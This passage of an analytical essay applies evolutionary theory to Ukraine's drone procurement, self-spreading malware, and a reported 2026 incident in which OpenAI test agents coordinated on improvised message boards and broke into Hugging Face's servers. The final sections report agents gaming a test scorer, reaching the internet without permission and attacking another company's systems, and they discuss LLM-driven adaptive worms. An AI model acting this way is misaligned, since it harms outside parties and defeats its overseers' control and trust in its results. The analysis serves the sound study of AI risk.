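|---|---|---|---|
| Radio FPV against a soldier | $350 | 15% | 0.6 |
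| Radio FPV against a drone operator | $350 | 15% | 1.2 |
| FPV with terminal guidance against a soldier | $450 | 75% | 2.3 |
| FPV with 50 km of fibre against a soldier | $2,850 | 100% | 0.5 |
| FPV with 50 km of fibre against a tank | $2,850 | 100% | 1.6 |

On these figures, the points strongly favour terminal guidance, and they also favour using long fibre-optic drones only on valuable targets. A design with a low *R* can stay in use, because the state also supplies drones outside the scheme and a unit can spend its points on something else. The second row shows how much the result depends on the people who set the rewards. The same drone with the same hit rate goes from a net loss of points to a net gain when the target is an operator.

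Officials have repeatedly changed the rewards. They doubled the points for killing infantry as Russia relied on it more. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system* describes extra points for innovative drone use and the scheme's extension to snipers and helicopter crews. People wrote the procurement formula and can rewrite it, although the ministry says automatic ratings eliminate "human intervention" from procurement. The scheme is a breeder scenario in which the breeder's goals are written down. It also resembles Darwin's unconscious selection, because officials approve the rule and not the fleet that results from it.

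Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* that by April 2026 units had used the scheme's points to order more than 181,000 items that year, worth 14 billion hryvnias. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist* that units also order through a second online store, DOT-Chain Defence, and that one in five of the drones the state procurement agency buys now reaches troops that way. Stocked items arrive in about eight days.

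Requiring video makes it harder for a manufacturer to win orders by overstating its hits, but it still favours results that a camera can record. A soldier told Molloy that laying mines by drone was critical and got too little attention, and a mine may not explode until weeks later, when nobody is filming. If the best units happen to prefer a mediocre drone, their high scores will also raise its rating, much as a useless gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one.

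The same incentive affects the official statistics. The ministry counted about 820,000 targets hit in 2025, and the army claimed nearly 180,000 in May 2026 alone. Since units earn equipment by proving hits, some of that growth may come from units filming their hits better rather than hitting more targets.

### Lewontin's conditions at the front

Drone designs vary widely. In August 2025 one state marketplace offered 138 models of FPV and bomber drones from 15 manufacturers, Janes reported. By November 2026 units could choose from 1,800 items of all kinds, according to *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine’s unique 1,800-item weapons store?* (Mukhina, 2026). Units can also buy components with their points and modify drones themselves. Standardisation limits this variety, however. Molloy writes that the industry has begun to consolidate because a "zoo of drones" is hard to supply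 and repair.

According to the government, the rating system gives designs different rates of reproduction. Fedorov predicted that ineffective products would not survive. Publishing each model's hits and later orders would show how strong the selection is. Without such data, readers know the rule and the total number of orders but can't calculate the covariance between success and reproduction that the Price equation requires.

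The inheritance condition is easy to meet, since a factory builds each drone from the same design as the last. But traits also spread between enemies, because both sides regularly copy each other's drones. The Ukrainian fibre-optic drone is the clearest example. StrategyPage says Russia copies Ukrainian designs after a delay of a few months or more, though it cites no evidence. Russia also got a design from outside the war. In 2022 it bought Shahed drones and the technology to make them from Iran, and it now mass-produces its own.

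Many of a drone's useful traits come from separate parts. The ZIR guidance system, for example, is about the size of a bar of soap and fits several kinds of drone, so it can spread through a fleet even as the drones that first carried it go out of production. Both armies buy cable from China, often from the same suppliers. In this war, components often outlast the drone designs that use them, and neither army keeps them to itself for long.

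Later drones can also learn from drones that have been destroyed. The strike videos that Ukraine collects for its points scheme help train AI models, according to *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered*. A drone that explodes on a truck adds a few seconds of footage to the data from which later drones may learn to recognise trucks.

The war therefore meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, but selection didn't necessarily cause most of the changes. If a manufacturer puts a new radio in every drone it builds, the fleet changes even if no design takes orders from another. This kind of change belongs to the second term of the Price equation, the difference between an individual and its successors. The changes in radio frequency from 2023 to 2025 probably came largely from such redesign. Selection played a larger part in the spread of fibre-optic drones, which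 armies bought more of because another kind of drone had stopped working.

### How much the drones decide for themselves

Operational autonomy has grown most clearly in drones that fly well beyond the front. The Hornet, an American-designed attack drone, costs about $5,000, has a range of up to 200 kilometres and carries a five-kilogram warhead. Ukrainian crews launch it towards an area, and it can then identify and track vehicles by itself, according to experts cited in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). A weapons analyst at Janes said the developers had trained the system on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

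CSIS found no fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, meaning ones that find, select and attack targets without help. Its data came largely from 2024, before the Hornet's campaign. Newer sources disagree about how much the Hornet does alone. Teslova's sources say it finds its own targets, while the Kyiv Independent and RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, call it semi-autonomous. None of them explains whether a person must approve each strike when the link is working, or what the drone does when the link fails.

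Such strikes are still a tiny part of the war. RSIS counts 130 medium-range strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, the month in which the Ukrainian army claimed nearly 180,000 targets. The count is too low because analysts can confirm only some strikes, but the true number would have to be more than 100 times as high to reach even a tenth of the total.

Claims of autonomy also need careful reading. Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, has a headline about AI that finds and strikes targets "without an operator". But the soldier he quotes describes software that spots a target a kilometre away and marks it with a small square, which sounds more like helping a pilot than replacing one. Attacks without infantry can also be under close human control. In 2026 Ukraine announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position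 with no infantry. CSIS noted that in a similar attack in December 2024, people steered the ground robots by remote control.

In other parts of the war, armies have worked to keep human pilots. Ukraine's interceptor drones, which ram or shoot down Russian attack drones, at first needed a pilot nearby. In March 2026 pilots made the first confirmed interceptions by remote operation, and the ministry then began expanding a system that lets them work from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. One of Molloy's interviewees said that every producer was working towards fully autonomous interceptors but that "they are not there yet". A fast, reliable link can make human pilots more useful, which reduces the pressure on an army to replace them.

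Fibre-optic drones are the best evidence that jamming favours any remedy that works, not just autonomy. A person sees through the drone's camera and steers it by cable all the way to the target, even along a corridor and into a basement, where a radio-controlled drone would lose its signal.

The price of fibre-optic cable may now favour autonomy instead. A long spool used to cost $300, which made cable a cheap alternative to AI. It now costs $2,500, at least 25 times as much as a terminal guidance module. The module can't fully replace cable, because it needs a target its camera can see, while cable lets the pilot search for one. But if China restricted its fibre exports, armies would have a strong reason to buy more autonomous drones, even if jamming stayed the same.

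### What happens to drones that survive

Most FPVs destroy themselves when they succeed, as the earlier argument about expendable weapons assumed. But an attack drone must survive until impact, which is difficult. Ukraine's air force claimed to have stopped 94 per cent of the drones that Russia launched on 13 and 14 May 2026 (1,473 of 1,567). Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, for a similarly low success rate for Ukrainian drones. Such losses favour drones that fly low, take unexpected routes or come in large numbers.

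Surviving the attack matters when the drone is expensive. Molloy reports that the Vampire, a heavy Ukrainian bomber that drops its load and flies home, was the most effective strike system of 2025, according to data from the points scheme. Heavy drones of this type cost about $20,000. At 12 points a soldier, one would have to kill about 15 soldiers to earn enough points to cover its price, so it must usually come back several times. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s E-300 drone bombers come home full of bullet holes* describes another reusable bomber that returns damaged and flies again the next day.

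So the war has favoured toughness and evasion in some drones, because people value the money these traits save. This is persistence only in a weak sense, since a bomber that turned back early would survive more often but drop fewer bombs, and its rating would fall. Some fibre-optic drones land beside a road and wait for a vehicle, which the Institute for the Study of War calls lying in ambush, but they do so on the instructions of an operator at the other end of the cable. There is no evidence in this record that any drone resists being recalled or switched off by its own side.

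Reproductive autonomy has not grown, because people still decide how many drones the factories build. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence celebrates the country's independence from foreign manufacturers in *95% of drones procured for the Defence Forces are Ukrainian-made*, but the drones contain many foreign parts. Molloy describes an almost total dependence on China for magnets, motors, microelectronics and processors.

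No self-copying weapon has been used in the war, so it can't show whether such weapons would outlast the ones that people order. A longer war of the same kind wouldn't show this either, because a ministry or a unit would still decide on each new round of production. The war does show that a large army can select among weapons very quickly while keeping control of their reproduction, which weakens the idea that speed alone would force it to give up that control.

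### Human judgement and the talks in Geneva

Armies have their own reasons to limit autonomy. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could malfunction and endanger friendly forces or civilians. He expected operators to remain necessary in the medium term. One of Molloy's interviewees mentioned "pretty substantial legal barriers" to letting drones choose and attack targets.

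National rules leave considerable room for autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of the American defence department's Directive 3000.09 required weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it didn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack. If a weapon couldn't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it had to break off or seek an operator's input. A jammed drone can't contact an operator, so it would have to break off. Breaking off would earn no points under a scheme like Ukraine's, so cautious designs would lose orders unless officials also rewarded restraint.

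International rules would have to come mainly from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before the treaty's review conference that November, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, lists Ukraine among the states that backed or would accept a new protocol, even though Ukraine uses some of the most autonomous drones in the war.

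The conference ran for five days and ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. Diplomats told reporters that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections to procedure (InfoCom, 2026). The members gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with limits on the rest.

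The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a binding text in 2028 as well. Some observers suggest negotiating outside the convention, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States and Russia never joined that ban. A treaty like the one the Red Cross proposes would regulate how weapons choose and attack targets. It would limit operational autonomy, but it might not cover a program that copied itself through an enemy's computers without selecting anyone to attack.

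## What self-spreading software and AI agents have done on real networks

Worms, programs that copy themselves through other people's computers, have existed since the 1980s, and governments have released some as weapons. Unlike the drones in Ukraine, worms multiply without anyone ordering each new copy.

### Mirai and Hajime

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, infected home routers, security cameras and video recorders that still had their factory passwords. Manos Antonakakis and colleagues found in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017) that the number of infected devices doubled about every 75 minutes and reached nearly 65,000 in the first 20 hours. It later peaked at about 600,000. Mirai's operators used this botnet (a network of hijacked machines under common control) to flood websites with traffic until they failed.

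One of Mirai's makers published the source code at the end of September 2016, and other people soon released their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. Some versions tried new passwords or attacked other kinds of devices. The versions also competed, because a new copy of Mirai shut down rival malware on the device, including other versions of Mirai. All three of Lewontin's conditions held, although people wrote the new versions.

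Mirai couldn't reproduce entirely on its own either. An infected device looked for new victims and sent their details to a server, which then installed the program on them. If the operators lost that server, their version stopped spreading. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but other infected devices could soon find that device again, so the botnet lasted even though individual copies were short-lived.

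Hajime, a worm that researchers discovered in October 2016, targeted the same devices as Mirai but had no central server that could be shut down. Its copies passed updates to one another instead. In April 2017 the security company Kaspersky Lab estimated that Hajime had infected almost 300,000 devices. The worm blocked Mirai's usual ways of getting in and displayed a message whose author claimed to be securing systems. Researchers found no attack code in it. Its copies accepted only updates cryptographically signed by its author, so a person still controlled how Hajime changed, but not where it spread.

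### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet, which came to light in June 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The New York Times attributed it to the United States and Israel in 2012, but neither government has officially admitted making it. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so a remote operator couldn't reach them, but a program that copied itself from machine to machine could. It also infected many computers that its makers had no interest in. By September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40 per cent of them outside Iran.

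Symantec's analysts found that Stuxnet checked the date and stopped spreading after 24 June 2012, and that an earlier version had an end date of 4 July 2009. A covert weapon works only until the enemy notices it, and every unnecessary copy is another chance for someone to find it, so Stuxnet's makers had good reason not to let it spread indefinitely.

An end date stops a program from spreading only if its copies keep the code that checks the date. Suppose one copy in a million lost that code by accident but could still spread. Among 100,000 copies, the chance of at least one such accident is about 10 per cent, and after the end date only that copy's descendants would still be multiplying. Stuxnet's end date worked, as far as anyone has reported.

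NotPetya's makers were much less careful. In June 2017 attackers hid it in an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used. It spread by itself across each company's network and soon made the computers unusable. It also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft and multinationals with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. In February 2018 the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military.

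NotPetya did enormous damage, but it failed as a self-reproducing system because it disabled the computers it needed to make more copies. It left no lasting lineage, but like a one-way attack drone, it could serve its makers without surviving.

Its spread abroad may also have made Russia more cautious. Microsoft reported in June 2022 that Russia was careful to confine its data-destroying software to particular networks inside Ukraine. So at least in the first months of the full-scale invasion, a much bigger war led Russia to rely less on uncontrolled copying. A worm that escapes can damage the attacker's own companies or bring another country into the war.

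### Who wrote the variants

Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami report in *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2011) that attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007. As far as the three knew, people had engineered all of them. Adami, a physicist, helped create Avida, and Ször worked at Symantec.

Many viruses changed their own code whenever they copied themselves, but only to look different. Iliopoulos and colleagues call this "cryptic variation" and distinguish it from changes in what the program does. Defenders who learn to recognise such a virus's behaviour can catch every disguised copy.

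They also claim that copies which differ only in appearance all reproduce equally well. That is too strong, since a scanner that identifies copies by appearance will delete some and miss others. But if the disguise changes with every copy, offspring don't inherit the one that got their parent past the scanner, so selection can't build on it.

A few changes did arise by accident while malware was spreading. The table sets some of them beside changes that people planned.

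| Malware | What changed | Where the change came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | Passwords and types of target | People editing the published code | Infected more kinds of device |
| Self-disguising viruses | Appearance of every copy | A routine that the author wrote | Harder to recognise, same behaviour |
| CIH, a Windows virus | An unimportant stretch of code | Random damage | Most scanners missed the new variant |
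| Word macro viruses | Thousands of damaged versions | A fault in Microsoft Word | Damaged copies could still spread if one key command survived |
| Word macro viruses sharing a document | Code of two viruses merged | Infection of the same file | New combinations |

Accidents like these rarely led to anything more complex. Ray's point about brittle code applied here, since programs for ordinary PC processors tolerate random changes in only a fraction of a per cent of their code. Iliopoulos and colleagues suggested that malware could avoid this problem by borrowing working pieces of other software instead of mutating at random. They knew of some failed attempts at self-evolving malware but no successful one.

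Iliopoulos and colleagues expected malware to evolve quickly once it started evolving. In a laboratory experiment, bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on a new substance, and the researchers thought malware could go through that many generations within weeks. Doing so in three weeks would require a new generation every minute. At Mirai's early pace, counting each doubling as a generation, it would take four and a half years.

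*Taking the redpill* (2011) notes that antivirus scanners keep malware under constant selective pressure, so a lack of selection wasn't the obstacle. Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, compares 25 years of malware to ecological succession, in which grasses on bare ground give way to shrubs and then trees. He attributes the changes in malware to outside disturbances, competition between malicious programs and the response of antivirus software. The comparison suits software that people write, because a new program can replace an old one without descending from it, as trees replace grasses.

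The worm WannaCry is a clearer case of selection among descendants. It infected more than 200,000 computers in May 2017 and demanded ransoms for their files. Before running, it tried to contact a web address and stopped if it got an answer, so a researcher who registered the address halted most of the outbreak within hours. Two years later, the security company Sophos was still blocking millions of infection attempts a month. Nearly all came from versions that ignored the web address and whose damaged ransom program couldn't encrypt anything.

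Someone had apparently edited the worm to remove the check, so this variation too had a human source, but nobody had to choose which copies survived. Copies that locked up a computer drew its owner's attention, while the damaged ones could keep spreading unnoticed for years. Selection on a real network favoured persistence and, in this case, harmlessness. Iliopoulos and colleagues had thought that malware might evolve mostly into harmless forms, as biological parasites often do.

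### Boudry's natural experiment

Boudry calls viruses and worms a "decades-long natural experiment" in self-spreading software. They have had billions of machines to attack since the 1980s, and they haven't taken over the internet or caused civilisation to collapse. He therefore expects an arms race with feral AI rather than a catastrophe. One of his readers added that every processor belongs to somebody, and that an AI improving itself on stolen computers would need too many of them to stay hidden.

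This is good evidence against the idea that any program able to copy itself will overwhelm its opponents. It is weaker evidence that defenders can eliminate such a program, since WannaCry kept spreading long after its first outbreak. Most of those decades were also peaceful enough for companies in different countries to share warnings and repairs. Luck sometimes helped too. Maersk rebuilt its network using the only surviving copy of some essential data, which was on a server in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before NotPetya arrived.

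The main reply is that worms couldn't redesign themselves. Boudry describes them as "constantly mutating", but most mutations changed only their appearance, and people made most of the improvements. The experiment therefore tested human authors against human defenders far more than it tested evolution. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues note in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that older worms such as WannaCry exploited flaws their creators had chosen in advance, so fixing those flaws could stop them. A worm that uses a language model can work out a different attack for each computer.

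A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose each infected computer would infect *R*<sub>0</sub> others if none had the fix, and a share *v* of computers now has it. If the worm can find another way into a share *a* of the fixed computers, then each infection leads on average to

$$R = R_0\,\big[(1-v) + a\,v\big]$$

The worm spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below. In an invented example with *R*<sub>0</sub> = 5 and 90 per cent of computers fixed, an old-fashioned worm (*a* = 0) has *R* = 0.5 and dies out. A worm that gets into 30 per cent of the fixed computers (*a* = 0.3) has *R* = 1.85 and keeps spreading. Defenders could also use AI to find and fix flaws faster, which would lower *a*.

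### Malware that calls a language model

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malware it linked with moderate confidence to a Russian military intelligence hacking group. Once on a victim's computer, LameHug sent prompts to a language model on an outside server and ran the commands it returned. This gave the malware some operational autonomy, but it could not reproduce on its own. It also depended on a service that somebody else could switch off.

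Google's security researchers reported a more relevant program, PROMPTFLUX, in November 2025. It was designed to ask Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code, and one version was meant to do so every hour. It also tried to copy itself to USB drives and shared folders. A worm with both features would have a source of variation that doesn't depend on random errors. But PROMPTFLUX was still experimental, and its author had disabled the rewriting function in the version that Google examined. Even if the function had worked, it would mostly have produced more cryptic variation, because the requests were for new disguises.

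Reports of AI-powered malware need checking. In August 2025 the security company ESET said it had found the first AI-powered ransomware. The program turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University.

The worm that Guan and colleagues describe is also a research demonstration. It runs models with downloadable weights on the computers it has infected, so no AI company can stop it by closing an account. In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) quotes their account that when one copy fails to break into a difficult target, others try again, each with a fresh line of reasoning. If each copy has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting in, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64 per cent. Clark thinks people may need to release their own AI agents to act like white blood cells.

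Trying many approaches would become evolution only if the worm's copies also passed on what had worked, as notes or altered instructions. A language model can write those notes, so this is a much smaller step than getting useful code from random damage.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company's computers although nobody had told them to. Their main target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym, and had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.

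The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who spent six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

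The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI found that agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Many agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators couldn't determine why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

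OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, 11 days after the main message board appeared and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier warnings that the company had missed. During training in May, agents had left each other notes and reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. An army could take at least as long to notice suspicious activity by its software agents, particularly if the people watching them were also fighting a war.

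### Motives, and a willingness to fail

The agents' actions are best predicted by assuming that they were trying to pass their tests. Early reports, such as Fortune (2026), described them as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents acted on the assumption that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI wasn't running any such check.

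Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Wijk and colleagues had AI models sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

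| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail, and they warn that the AI models doing the analysis were often unreliable. Still, no category concerns an agent's own survival. OpenAI describes its models as persistent, meaning that they rarely gave up on a task.

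Some agents risked their own success to gather information for the others. One coordinator told an agent to go ahead with an experiment if it would accept "permadeath", and the agent went ahead because it had concluded that it would fail anyway. Another agent cancelled an experiment after calculating that it would endanger its own result for too little benefit. These choices fit an effort to get a good score, shared or individual, much better than a general drive to stay in operation.

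Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few hesitated on ethical grounds, and at least one refused to take part, but these concerns rarely changed what the group did. OpenAI later repeated the tests with the software and instructions that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

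### Was there copying, inheritance or selection?

OpenAI's researchers had launched every agent for the test, and the group grew as agents came across the message board and joined. The attack is therefore strong evidence of operational autonomy and cooperation, but not of reproductive autonomy. The agents used skills that would help an agent copy itself, but they used them to cheat on a test.

However, one agent did inherit knowledge from another, a form of inheritance that Lewontin's conditions allow. The agent that started the main board was running short of its allotted resources when a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger allowance. The first agent gave its notes to the second, which called it "my predecessor" and went on to organise hundreds of others.

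Conventions spread in the same way. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent apparently came up with the same idea independently, because the main list of messages had grown too long. This time other agents adopted it, and one that saw a mailbox the next day explicitly copied the pattern. Agents also began signing messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation, and a later group that rediscovered the board took up the practice. These conventions were variants that left different numbers of successors, but copying them didn't produce more agents.

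The closest thing to selection on the agents themselves in this case is OpenAI's reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. In one training task, an agent meant to recreate a hidden program copied it instead, and the training rewarded this. OpenAI found that cheating, probing of infrastructure and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication all increased during training runs that contributed to the research model, although the total rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant.

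Such habits could persist in the model's weights even after the messages were gone. On 6 July, OpenAI had replaced the software behind an earlier message board, which erased its contents. Two days later, agents that had never seen those messages were building new boards. Their model had trained while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea come to them more readily.

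That is a breeder scenario, because OpenAI set the rewards and decided which models to train and run. It supports the warning by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that breeders can select for something they didn't intend. Boudry can fairly answer that OpenAI, as the selector, remained in charge. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that the research model's whole family was shut down, and two days later it stopped training and running the models derived from it.

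On 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more version that it had missed. The oversight did no reported harm, because the version was still on OpenAI's own computers, where the company could reach it. WannaCry's descendants were on machines belonging to thousands of different owners, many of whom didn't know their machines were infected.
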